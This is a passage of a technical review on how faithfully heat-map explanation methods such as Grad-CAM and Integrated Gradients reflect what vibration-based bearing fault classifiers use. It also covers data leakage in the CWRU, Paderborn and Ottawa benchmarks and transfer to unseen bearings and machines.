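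Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, keep the position by multiplying each activation by its own gradient and only then adding up the feature maps. The table compares the two methods for activations of (1, 1), before the usual step that sets negative totals to zero:

| Gradients at 3 kHz and 1 kHz | Average | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
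|---|---|---|---|
| +2, −2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |
| +2, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| +3, −1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 3, −1 |

In the middle row, Grad-CAM highlights a frequency that has no effect on the score. In the last row, it highlights evidence against the fault as if it were evidence for it. The same kind of error occurs with real networks. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image classifier that could not use the lower part of the picture. Most of the Grad-CAM family still gave that part positive scores.

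HiResCAM is guaranteed to show how much each position contributes to the class score if the last convolutional layer feeds a single fully connected layer. The score is then a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the map shows the terms of that sum. The guarantee no longer holds if there are more layers in between. Grad-CAM gives the same map as HiResCAM if the network averages each feature map over all positions before the final layer, because every cell in a feature map then has the same gradient. But this averaging, like global max-pooling, discards the position of a peak.

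### Removing what the map marks

A deletion test checks a heat map against the network's behaviour. The program ranks the parts of the input by their heat-map values, removes them from the highest down, and records the network's output after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order. The results are two areas:

D = ∫₀¹ p_c(input without its top share s) ds

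I = ∫₀¹ p_c(empty input plus the top share s) ds

A faithful map should give a small D, because the class probability falls quickly, and a large I. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), a study of image classifiers, subtracts D from I to give a single score. Both areas depend only on the ranking, so they can't be used to detect that a map rates one region ten times too high.

The insertion and deletion tests can also disagree. If either of two resonance bands is enough for the network to predict the correct class, a map that marks only one band does well on insertion but badly on deletion, because the other band keeps the predicted probability of that class high. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists both tests among several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Another measure is whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Integrated Gradients passes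 this test by construction, even when the individual values are uninformative.

In *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025) ran a deletion test on vibration and sound recordings from a large electrical switch. The vibration came from single switching operations rather than rotation, and the faults were weakened springs or thinned damper oil. Three accelerometers and a microphone gave spectrograms with 51,200 values per operation. The researchers grouped the recordings by clustering, then trained a one-layer classifier on top of a convolutional encoder to reproduce the groups. They explained the classifier with Integrated Gradients, using the average healthy spectrogram as the baseline, and then zeroed up to 30 per cent of the values. Removing the values that Integrated Gradients ranked highest changed the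 predicted class's probability much more than removing random ones.

Random removal is a weak comparison, though. Integrated Gradients multiplies averaged gradients by the difference between the recording and a healthy baseline, so its highest values tend to lie where that difference is largest. Ranking by the difference alone, without using the network, might also beat random removal. Hsu and colleagues plotted such differences but reported no deletion test on them.

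*Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, a study of heart scans, uses tougher controls. Its Grad-CAM maps had only 4 by 4 values, enlarged 28-fold. The study compared them with random 4 by 4 maps enlarged in the same way and with a smooth central blob of matching width. For a vibration spectrogram, a natural control would be the same heat map shifted along the frequency axis, which would keep its shape but mark the wrong frequencies.

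### What to put in the gap

Every deletion test must replace the removed values with something, and zero means different things in different inputs. In a raw signal, a stretch of zeros means no vibration, which never happens in a running machine. In a standardised spectrum, zero is the average level. In a spectrogram in decibels relative to 1 g, the acceleration of gravity, zero represents a vibration of 1 g, which may be stronger than anything else in the spectrogram. Filling a region with zeros would then create a bright patch, and the network's output might change because of the patch.

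The choice of filler affects which method scores best. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, Grad-CAM and another method were always the top two on deletion, but which of them scored higher depended on the filler. Tang and colleagues warn that unrealistic masking can also distort fidelity scores for machine faults.

On CWRU recordings with four classes, *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) found that attribution by simple masking or scaling performed poorly in the envelope domain for healthy and ball-fault samples. A plausible reason for the healthy class is that engineers recognise it by the absence of peaks, so there is no peak for masking to remove. Adding a peak at the fault frequency would better test what keeps the "healthy" score high.

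Filling the masked region with data from a healthy bearing at the same speed and load avoids the worst artefacts. Applying the same mask to healthy recordings is also a useful check. If the network then classifies them as faulty, the mask is adding features that the network associates with faults.

### Randomising the network

A heat map that explains what a network has learnt should change when the learning is undone. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heat map with the original after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network can't have learnt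 any real relation between pictures and classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

On photographs and small images, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no training.

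Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. A bird was still recognisable in their maps after many layers had random weights, because both methods multiply the gradients by the input. For the same reason, bursts in a raw vibration signal would still be visible in the map even if the gradients were random. A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that Integrated Gradients did respond to randomised weights without this multiplication.

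Passing the test is weak evidence that a method is reliable, since Grad-CAM passed and its maps still go blank when gradients cancel. That result also depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. By one measure of visual structure, Grad-CAM's maps from a large image network stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

### Shifting the input

Another test changes the input and the network together so that their effects cancel. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every input and corrected for it in the first layer. If a neuron there computes w·x + b, they replaced b with b − w·m, which gives

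w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

The two networks have the same weights, gradients and outputs, so their heat maps should match. The plain gradient gave identical maps, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different ones. Kindermans and colleagues could choose m so that a chequered pattern appeared in the heat map of a handwritten digit.

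A change of units can cause such a shift in vibration data. Converting acceleration from g to metres per second squared adds 19.8 dB to every value of a decibel spectrum. Suppose the fault score rises by 1 for each decibel in either of two bands, and a recording has levels of −10 and −30 dB relative to 1 g. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero then both give attributions of −10 and −30. After conversion to metres per second squared, both give 9.8 and −10.2. The first band now counts as evidence for the fault instead of against it, although neither the machine nor the network's decision has changed.

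Using a healthy recording in the same unit as the baseline removes the problem. If its levels in the two bands are −20 and −30 dB relative to 1 g, Integrated Gradients gives 10 and 0 in either unit. This supports the healthy baseline that Tang and colleagues recommend. However, the map then explains only the difference from that particular recording, and the map for another healthy recording may be almost empty.

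Kindermans and colleagues show that no simple baseline is reliable under every shift. A baseline set to the darkest value in the data worked under a constant shift but not under the chequered one. An analyst therefore has to state the baseline along with the map, since choosing a different baseline means asking a different question.

### Repeating with noise and new seeds

The simplest checks are to recompute the map after adding a little noise to the recording, or after training a second network from a different random seed (the number that sets the network's starting weights).

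Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, ran both checks alongside deletion and insertion. Their networks predict how many more cycles a simulated jet engine will last, from temperatures, pressures and similar readings, so this is neighbouring evidence and not a test of a vibration classifier. The deletion column gives the change in the prediction, in engine cycles, after zeroing the top 20 per cent of values. The other two columns give rank correlations between maps, where 1 means the same order:

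| Method | Deletion | Agreement under noise | Agreement between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 35.8 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion | 35.3 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights | 12.6 | 0.98 | not tested |

Stability under noise did not distinguish the methods. A method that always returned the same heat map would get a perfect stability score of 1. Attention weights were as stable as the others, but removing the parts of the input they marked had about a third as much effect. They came from a different type of network, so the comparison isn't exact.

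The moderate agreement between seeds is harder to interpret. The maps may be unreliable, or the two networks may use different readings and both maps may be right. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by running the deletion test for each map on both networks. If each map predicts its own network's behaviour better than the other network's, the networks do use different readings. Under either explanation, a heat map from one trained network is weak evidence that networks of that design learn the fault frequency in general.

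Tang and colleagues point out that a stability test is valid only if the altered signal still represents the same fault. If added noise masks a weak outer-ring fault, a faithful map should change.

Nguyen and colleagues say that papers on predictive maintenance still under-report all these checks. Published examples of weight randomisation and the input-shift test are especially hard to find for bearing classifiers. Researchers working on machine signals have more often checked heat maps by using tasks with a known answer or by removing frequency bands.

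### A task with a known answer

Mey and Neufeld built a synthetic task in which they knew what separates the classes. Each signal contains a sine of rising frequency, like that of a motor speeding up, and two higher tones of constant frequency. In one class, they clipped the rising sine at ±0.7. For a sine of amplitude 1, this lowers the main spectral line to 0.81 and adds a line of about 0.11 at three times its frequency, along with weaker lines at higher frequencies. The constant tones occur in both classes, so a good map should not highlight them.

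The networks classified every test signal correctly, whether they received ordinary spectra or spectra in orders of the shaft rate. The heat maps were less successful:

| Method | Map for the clipped class | Map for the unclipped class |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Extra lines; constant tones dark | Regions with no relevant content, mostly at high frequencies |
| Relevance propagation | Extra lines and constant tones | Rising sine and constant tones |
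| LIME, one map per class | Broad band just above the rising sine | The same band |

LIME came closest to being true to the network, but its map is coarse and does not explain any individual recording. Relevance propagation mostly reproduced the spectrum with its faint parts enhanced.

Mey and Neufeld also counted pixels and found that relevance propagation and LIME identified more of the relevant ones than Grad-CAM did, while Grad-CAM and LIME had almost no false positives. The false-positive count understates Grad-CAM's errors, however. A pixel could count as a false positive only if it had appreciable energy in the unclipped spectrum, so highlighting an empty region did not add to the count. The correlation between the map and the relevant pixels does reflect this error, and it was negative for Grad-CAM on the unclipped class.

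Even here, the designer knows what separates the classes but not which of those differences the network uses. Clipping changes both the height of the main line and the lines above it, and a network could reach 100 per cent accuracy with either cue. LIME left the main line dark, which would be an omission only if the network used that line, and whether it did still has to be tested.

Mey and Neufeld then used recordings from an electric motor with no bearing faults, run with and without an imbalance (a weight fixed off-centre on the rotating shaft). Accuracy was 99.66 per cent with ordinary spectra and 98.49 per cent with orders. An imbalance shakes the machine once per turn, so the expected evidence is a line that moves with the shaft speed.

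On ordinary spectra, Grad-CAM highlighted such moving lines for the imbalance class. Relevance propagation mainly highlighted resonances at constant frequencies, and LIME highlighted one region below 500 Hz and another near 2,000 Hz. On order spectra, relevance propagation clearly marked the first and second orders, while Grad-CAM's map became faint. A study that tried only one method on one kind of input could therefore have reported either a clear match with the physics or a clear mismatch.

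Mey and Neufeld judge each of the three methods only partially successful. They note that all three marked a large share of the input as relevant, and that it still needs to be tested whether the network stays accurate when the parts marked as irrelevant are removed.

### What the colours hide

The same attributions can look quite different depending on how they are plotted. In an earlier version of their paper, Mey and Neufeld suggested that their logarithmic colour scale for relevance propagation might be why the constant tones looked important. On a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, a value of 0.01 sits a third of the way up, although it is 1 per cent of the maximum. The version published in the journal *Sensors* uses a linear scale, and the tones are still bright, so the logarithmic scale can't be the whole explanation.

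The published maps cut off extreme values at chosen quantiles. Without this cropping, a single outlier can make everything else look black. But cropping at the 95th percentile, for example, gives the top 5% of pixels the same brightest colour, so an engineer cannot tell whether one line dominates the map or fifty lines contribute equally.

Discarding the sign is more serious because it hides which frequencies count against the fault. If two frequencies have attributions of 2 and −2, keeping only positive values, as Mey and Neufeld did for Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, turns these into 2 and 0. Plotting absolute values turns them into 2 and 2.

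The randomisation tests give another reason to keep the sign. Adebayo and colleagues randomised many layers of a network and found that maps from Integrated Gradients still resembled the originals when they ignored the sign. When they included it, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The sign was thus the part of the map that depended most clearly on training. A two-colour scale centred on zero, with the same limits for every map in a paper, would preserve it.

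### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, compared heat maps from four methods with the measured effect of removing frequency bands. They used microphone recordings of 14 types of machine, some of them toys, and a network that scores how abnormal a sound is without naming the fault. They divided each spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero and recorded how much the output changed. Then they computed the rank correlation between these changes and the average heat-map value in each band. One of the methods, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

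| Method | Overall | Bearing | Range over the 14 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.889 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.054 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.424 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.311 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients had about the same average correlation, but Grad-CAM's varied far more between machine types. It was very high for toy cars and negative for three machine types. For bearings it was practically zero, so the Grad-CAM map for bearings did not show which bands mattered.

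The paper's p-values are less trustworthy than its correlations. For band saws, SmoothGrad's correlation of 0.090 has a reported p-value of 0.000, while Grad-CAM's much larger correlation of 0.640 has a p-value of 0.120. Both correlations come from the same recordings, so one would expect the larger one to have the smaller p-value.

Occlusion scores highest partly because it resembles the test, as Buck and colleagues acknowledge. Both mask part of the input and measure the change in output, though occlusion masks small patches and the test masks whole bands. Occlusion's score of 0.884 therefore mainly shows that masking small patches predicts the effect of masking larger ones. Even allowing for this resemblance, the other three methods' maps were weak predictors of the effect of masking a band.

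The test puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage because it ignores the direction of the change. A band counts as important even if removing it makes the sound seem more abnormal, but a standard Grad-CAM map leaves that band dark because it shows only positive evidence. The test also lacks a comparison with loudness. If the loudest band usually has the largest effect, a plain copy of the spectrogram might score as well as some of these methods.

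Another objection is that Buck and colleagues may have retrained the network after each removal. Suppose two bands carry the same information and the original network uses only the lower one. A network retrained without the lower band can learn to use the higher one, so its output may hardly change. Retraining therefore tests whether a band is replaceable, whereas a heat map is supposed to explain the original network.

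The paper is inconsistent on this point. Its overview describes retraining and retesting the network on the altered inputs, but the procedure for the correlations mentions only masking. A separate experiment on accuracy clearly did involve retraining. On one of the two sets of machines, leaving out the lowest band reduced the area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking an abnormal sound above a normal one) from 73.5 to 63.0 per cent, while leaving out the highest band raised it to 76.8. If the correlations come from masking alone, the objection no longer applies, but the network was then tested on spectrograms with an empty band, which were absent from its training data. I would put more weight on the differences between the three gradient-based methods than on any single correlation.

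The bands are also very wide for bearing work. The lowest one would contain the CWRU bearing's outer-ring fault frequency and its multiples up to the fourteenth, so even a perfect correlation couldn't show that a map highlights the fault frequency itself. The 250 Hz bands that *FedMamba-ChebKAN* removed from CWRU signals would allow a finer test, at least for resonances.

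## Does the network recognise the fault or the test rig?

Even a faithful heat map that marks a resonance band doesn't show why the band helps the network. The damage may have changed the band. Or every recording of that fault may have come from one bearing, fitted once into one test stand, and the network may have learnt to recognise that assembly. To investigate this, Liefstingh and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CWRU spectrograms and then altered the spectrograms to find out which information the networks needed.

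### Removing the timing, then the resonances

The smaller network has 69,644 adjustable parameters. About four-fifths of these are in the final layer, which has a separate weight for every feature at every position in a 12 by 12 grid. Each row of the grid covers nearly 500 Hz, so the network can easily learn how a signal's energy is distributed over frequency. The larger network, based on a leading published design, has 6,463,180 parameters. Over ten splits of the data into training and test sets, mean accuracy on the twelve classes was 94.58 per cent for the smaller network and 97.7 per cent for the larger one.

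The Grad-CAM maps had horizontal bands at the resonances. To test whether the networks also used the way those bands changed over time, Liefstingh and colleagues made two altered versions of each spectrogram. A simplified formula for the energy at frequency f and time t shows the effect of each:

S(f, t) = |H(f)|² · E(f, t)

Here H is the transfer function, and E is the energy of the impacts before they pass through the structure. The first alteration replaces every row of the spectrogram by its mean over time, which leaves a picture of plain horizontal stripes. The second divides every row by its total energy before taking the logarithm:

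S(f, t) / Σₜ S(f, t) = E(f, t) / Σₜ E(f, t)

The transfer function cancels, so the resonance bands disappear and only the changes over time remain.

Both networks classified the striped pictures almost as well as the originals. On the equalised pictures their accuracy fell sharply, and they recognised only a few classes even partly. Liefstingh and colleagues doubt even those few successes, because a network also classified random noise, with high confidence, as the 0.021-inch outer-ring fault. A classifier without a "none of these" option has to assign noise to some class, but white noise also resembles an equalised spectrogram in having the same average energy in every row. If the network assigned all such flat pictures to the 0.021-inch outer-ring class, it would label equalised pictures of that fault correctly without recognising the fault.

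They repeated the experiment on SKF's own recordings of a 6206 ball bearing at 1,500 rpm. The recordings covered rectangular defects from 0.1 to 8 mm long, all engraved in the outer ring, at four positions and four loads. As before, the heat maps highlighted resonances, removing the timing had little effect, and equalising the rows ruined the classification.

Liefstingh and colleagues conclude that the networks had learnt average frequency profiles specific to the test setup and would not work on another machine or on the same machine in another configuration. They do not report training a network on one rig and testing it on the other, so their conclusion about new machines is a prediction.

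### What the alterations establish

The result for the striped pictures is the stronger of the two, because a network could lose accuracy on unfamiliar pictures but would hardly stay accurate on them by accident. These networks could therefore classify the recordings from the average frequency profile alone.

The earlier resolution calculation showed that these spectrograms contained very little information about the spacing of outer-ring impacts, so it doesn't follow that convolutional networks in general ignore the timing of impacts. A network that receives a raw signal or an envelope spectrum has more of this information available.

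Averaging over time may also preserve some timing information. Each 21-millisecond column of the spectrogram is long enough to contain three inner-ring impacts in the CWRU bearing. Regular impacts produce spectral lines 162 Hz, or about three pixels, apart. These lines stay in the same rows from one column to the next, so the average retains them. The lines blur when the balls slide, but a trace could remain.

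The long defects in the SKF data raise a similar doubt. In a bearing of that size at 1,500 rpm, a ball takes roughly 1.7 milliseconds to cross a 3 mm defect and 4.6 milliseconds to cross an 8 mm one. If the ball excites similar vibrations on entering and leaving, the two bursts interfere and produce ripples along the frequency axis, about 580 Hz apart for the shorter defect and 220 Hz for the longer. These ripples would survive the averaging too, so an average profile can contain real evidence of the defect's length.

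The failure on equalised pictures is harder to interpret. Equalising the rows removes every difference in the average profile, whatever caused it. If a sharp-edged pit excites the higher resonances more strongly than a worn one, that difference disappears along with the transfer function. The equalised pictures are also unlike anything in the training data, and Liefstingh and colleagues did not retrain the networks on them. Retraining would show whether the timing information that remains is enough for classification, but not what the original networks had used.

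A more realistic alteration would give a recording A of one fault the average profile of a recording B of another:

S′(f, t) = S_A(f, t) · P_B(f) / P_A(f)

where P_A and P_B are the average energies in each row. If the network's answer changed to the fault in B, it would be following the profile. The altered picture would still have ordinary-looking resonance bands, so its strangeness would be a less likely explanation.

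Even then, the profile might reflect either the fault or the rig. A transfer function identical in every recording couldn't help a network separate classes, so the profiles must have differed in some way between classes. Liefstingh and colleagues acknowledge that a defect can change the transfer function, and that this could explain the networks' good performance. They cite a 2021 study by Zhang, Borghesani and others that tracks damage growth through changes in natural frequency, but maintain that such information would not carry over to other machines. That may be too pessimistic, since an engineer could compare each machine with its own healthy baseline.

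Such a comparison depends on recognising the healthy state, but both SKF networks had an F1 score of zero for the healthy class. The F1 score combines the share of a class that a network finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct, so zero means that neither network correctly identified any healthy test piece. Their overall scores were still 0.837 and 0.880. A monitor built on either network would have reported damage in every healthy piece. The SKF experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the CWRU one. It shows that an average profile can distinguish outer-ring defects of different lengths, but not that it can distinguish damaged bearings from healthy ones.

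Liefstingh and colleagues also report two suggestive observations, but give no figures for them. In some cases a network classified correctly when given only the Grad-CAM map. When they grouped the CWRU heat maps for a given defect by pattern, the groups corresponded to different sensor positions. They infer that the networks had learnt several transfer functions for the same class instead of one feature of the defect, so adding sensor positions to the training data would not be enough to make a network generalise. But Grad-CAM maps tend to follow the strongest parts of the input, and the strongest bands differ between sensor positions. The maps could therefore form the same groups even if the networks relied on other features.

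### One bearing behind each class

In the CWRU data, the effects of a fault are easy to confuse with those of the rig's assembly. Smith and Randall applied three established diagnostic methods to the whole data set in 2015 and, as Liefstingh and colleagues report, found that the assembly of the rig affected the vibration more than the bearing defect did. This is mechanically plausible because refitting a bearing changes how tightly the parts press together, which changes the stiffness and damping of the structure. The resonances therefore move a little even if the bearing is the same.

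*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) reports that each combination of fault type, pit size and location in the CWRU data comes from a single damaged bearing. The four recordings of each bearing differ mainly in load. Any peculiarity of that bearing or its installation therefore coincides with the class label, and a network can use it, as well as the damage, to predict the class. If the experimenters had refitted many bearings with the same fault, these peculiarities would have averaged out.

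A task that treats every pit size as its own class, as the SKF study did, can't expose this. Each class has only one bearing, so if it is used for training, none is left for testing. Researchers can instead merge the sizes, train on two pits in the inner ring and test on a third. This doesn't work for the healthy class, because the data contain only one healthy configuration. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that any split of the healthy recordings puts the same bearings in both the training and test sets.

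Vieira and colleagues partly solved this problem. The motor has a bearing at each end, and in most recordings only one is damaged. They treated the signal from the sensor next to the undamaged bearing as healthy, then trained on healthy signals from one end of the motor and tested on those from the other. The training and test sets therefore share no healthy bearing. However, the method relies on each sensor recording mostly its own bearing, and vibration from the damaged bearing also travels through the motor.

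### The same network on familiar and unfamiliar bearings

Data leakage occurs when a test gives a network clues that it would not have in use. In bearing studies, it usually comes from cutting one long recording into short pieces and splitting them between the training and test sets. Leakage can occur even if the pieces do not overlap in time, because they share the same bearing, installation, load and background noise.

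Vieira and colleagues illustrate the effect with synthetic data. Each of 48 imaginary bearings has three features that weakly indicate a fault, and one strong feature that only identifies the bearing. The fault features average 1.5 for a damaged bearing and 0 for a healthy one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The best possible rule averages the three and compares the result with 0.75. Its accuracy is

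Φ(0.75 · √3) ≈ 0.903

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the test samples came from the training bearings, a simple linear classifier exceeded this limit by memorising which bearings were damaged. On new bearings it did worse than a small decision tree once there were at least four training bearings. Leakage had made the worse classifier look better.

Earlier comparisons on real recordings found that accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 40 to 60 per cent when researchers trained and tested on different bearings. But this split also left fewer bearings for training, which could have caused part of the fall. Vieira and colleagues removed this ambiguity by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings. They used a one-dimensional convolutional network with a wide first-layer filter and measured the area under the ROC curve, averaged over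 the fault types, for which guessing gives 50 per cent.

For networks that received the raw signal, the results were as follows:

| Source of the test recordings | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later parts of the training recordings | 100.0% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Training bearings at a new load, speed or severity | 100.0% | 86.9% | 90.2% |
| Bearings absent from training | 63.2% | 54.3% | 87.3% |

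The University of Ottawa data cover 20 bearings. In the middle row, only part of the Ottawa test set came from the training bearings.

The CWRU result is the most extreme. Each network learnt from just three recordings, one each of an inner-ring, outer-ring and ball fault, all with the same pit size and load. It then ranked recordings of the same three bearings at the other three loads perfectly, but did little better than guessing on other bearings. Many papers nevertheless treat a change of load as a demanding test.

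The new CWRU bearings also had different pit sizes, so the fall to 63.2 per cent combines the effects of a new bearing and a new fault severity, which can't be separated with these data. A useful diagnostic system would have to cope with both, so the lower figure is still the more relevant one.

The Ottawa gap is much smaller, probably because the experimenters recorded every bearing when it was healthy, slightly damaged and severely damaged. Recognising the bearing therefore doesn't reveal whether it is damaged, whereas in the CWRU and Paderborn data each bearing has only one label.

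Vieira and colleagues examined what one CWRU network had learnt by comparing, across recordings, the values of the 15 features with the largest weights for each fault type. The values were similar across recordings of the same bearing, even at different loads, but inconsistent across different bearings with the same inner- or outer-ring fault. Features for ball faults were more consistent across bearings, but other faults also triggered them. On new bearings, the network scored 94.8 per cent for inner-ring faults, 53.9 for outer-ring faults and 78.7 for ball faults. Either it had learnt something transferable about inner-ring faults, or the inner-ring bearings happened to resemble one another.

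This analysis supports part of the SKF study's conclusion without using heat maps or altered spectrograms. However, it does not show that the features describe resonances, as they could equally describe noise, the shape of the bursts or some other peculiarity of a bearing.

### Which input helps on a new bearing?

If networks rely on resonances, they should do better on unfamiliar bearings when given an input that largely hides resonances, such as the envelope spectrum. In a second set of experiments, Vieira and colleagues trained networks on more bearings, tuned the networks' settings and tested them on new bearings in 100 splits. They also tested a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. It received a few statistics of the signal and the heights of the envelope spectrum at the fault frequencies and their multiples. They calculated these frequencies from the shaft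 speed and the bearing's geometry.

| Classifier and input | CWRU | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, raw signal | 63.2% | 55.1% | 90.7% |
| Convolutional network, spectrum | 70.9% | 63.9% | 93.1% |
| Convolutional network, envelope spectrum | 74.5% | 79.6% | 89.9% |
| Random forest, selected features | 85.1% | 69.8% | 85.6% |

The CWRU and Paderborn results fit the resonance explanation because the envelope spectrum was the best input for the network in both. On the CWRU data, the random forest did even better. The Ottawa results don't fit, because the ordinary spectrum was the best input. All Ottawa recordings come from one rig at one speed and load, so a resonance that changes with damage could remain useful there across many bearings.

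Leakage hides these differences. When the test data came from the same recordings as the training data, all three inputs scored between 98.5 and 100 per cent on every data set, so a researcher would have had no reason to prefer the envelope spectrum.

The number of bearings also mattered. Scores rose when Vieira and colleagues trained on more bearings while keeping the total amount of training data roughly constant, so more recordings of the same few bearings are a poor substitute for more bearings.

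In their original paper on the Paderborn data, however, Lessmeier and colleagues reported 98.3 per cent accuracy with different bearings for training and testing, and a few later studies also report strong results. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. Their own scores varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for the envelope-spectrum network, so a result from a single favourable split can be misleading.

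### How common the problem is

Most published accuracies come from tests on bearings that the network was also trained on. Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 40 of 41 studies using the CWRU data had designs open to this bias. Another review found only six rigorous splits in 55 papers from 2020 to 2024. Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 more papers from 2025. Eight split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition and one gave no details. All 18 reported scores above 94 per cent. None described a split by bearing, though the sample is small and only ten of the papers were drawn at random.

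Pubalan, Jidin and colleagues (2026) followed the same practice in *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network*. They trained and tested separately at each CWRU load and presented this as a way to prevent leakage. This keeps the loads apart, but the same bearings appear in both the training and test data of every split. Accuracy ranged from 95.14 to 99.14 per cent. Each input lasted about 10 milliseconds (500 samples at 48,000 samples per second), barely longer than the gap between two outer-ring impacts, so the network had almost no chance to measure a fault frequency.

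Their Paderborn test is even easier to pass without recognising a fault. They took one recording of each of four bearings at each of four operating settings, and treated the 16 recordings as 16 classes. They then cut each recording into pieces of 1,200 samples, starting a new piece every 200 samples, so neighbouring pieces share five-sixths of their samples. They used 70 per cent of the pieces for training. If they assigned the pieces at random, about 91 per cent of the test pieces had at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The accuracy of 95.63 per cent measures how well the network identified which of the 16 recordings a piece came from.

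Neither the accuracy of such a network nor its heat map can show whether the highlighted band marks the fault or the individual bearing, even if a deletion test confirms that the network depends on that band.

### Tests at other speeds and on other machines

Testing at a new speed, as Decker and colleagues also did, is a step towards a realistic test. Medapati (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Multi-Sensor Data for Motor Condition Monitoring*, used four years of recordings from one test bed at the motor manufacturer ABB, covering 57 speeds up to 1,500 rpm. Medapati left out one speed at a time, trained a convolutional network on the others and reached 98.47 per cent accuracy on three classes. This is good evidence that the network coped with small changes of speed, as the speeds were on average only about 26 rpm apart. But it doesn't rule out reliance on the rig, because a network that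 relied on this test bed's resonances would also do well at a new speed.

Testing on another machine changes the bearing, the housing and the sensor position together. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test, which combined ten public bearing data sets, including CWRU and Paderborn. The model was 99.40 per cent accurate on five classes when the combined data were split at random. On a data set left out of training, its accuracy was between 20 and 63 per cent, with 33 per cent on CWRU and 41 per cent on Paderborn.

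Their model is built around a large language model and is not an ordinary convolutional network. It also receives the bearing's dimensions and the shaft speed, the information an engineer needs to calculate the fault frequencies. Evidently, the model still did not use this information reliably on a new machine.

Distinguishing healthy from damaged bearings transferred better, with accuracies from 63 to 91 per cent. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many recordings in each set were healthy, because a model that classified every recording as damaged would score well on a set with few healthy ones.

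A smaller test gave more varied results. *FreqCondNorm* (2026) trained a transformer, another type of neural network, on four data sets at a time and tested it on a fifth. Accuracy was 24.7 per cent on the CWRU data but 82.1 per cent on the MFPT bearing data. Zou and colleagues' model reached only 48 per cent on the MFPT data. A model can therefore transfer to a new machine in some cases, but success depends on the model and its training data as well as on the machine.

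Training a new final layer on labelled CWRU examples raised the accuracy of *FreqCondNorm* on the CWRU data from 24.7 to 73.7 per cent. The features learnt on other machines therefore contained some information that could separate the CWRU faults, but the original final layer did not map it to the correct faults for that rig.

Zou and colleagues found a similar recovery. After fine-tuning with five labelled samples per class at each of up to three operating settings, accuracy rose to 69 per cent on the CWRU data and from 20 to 96 per cent on recordings from Xi'an Jiaotong University. They conclude that the model had learnt transferable representations of faults. But they took the labelled and test samples from the same data set and did not split them by bearing, so some of the recovery may come from the model recognising individual bearings.

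## Do explanations in terms of frequency say more than explanations in time?

To tell whether a network relies on the repetition rate of the impacts or on the resonances of one test rig, an engineer needs to know which frequencies it uses, but a heat map of a raw vibration signal has only a time axis. The map can mark the bursts, but an engineer can already see those in the waveform. A second network trained on spectra would produce a map with a frequency axis, but that map would explain the second network rather than the original. Several methods instead keep the original network and express only its explanation in the frequency domain.

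### One network, two maps

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, give a small example in which an explanation over frequency is more informative than one over time. They built a network by hand to separate slow waves of about 1 Hz from faster ones of about 4 Hz. One kernel passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other passes those above, and a ReLU and an average turn their output into a score. Integrated Gradients computed over time marked samples at regular intervals, which gives little idea of how the network works. Integrated Gradients computed over frequency marked 1 Hz for a slow wave and 4 Hz for a fast one, which matches the network's design.

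A Fourier transform of the finished time map would give a different result. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies the signal by an averaged gradient. For the fast wave, both oscillate at 4 Hz, so their product oscillates at 8 Hz. The spectrum of the time map would therefore peak at a frequency that the signal doesn't contain. For a bearing, the spectrum of a map with one stripe per burst would peak at the fault frequency simply because the bursts come at that rate. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* cites two studies of machine faults that transformed time maps in this way.

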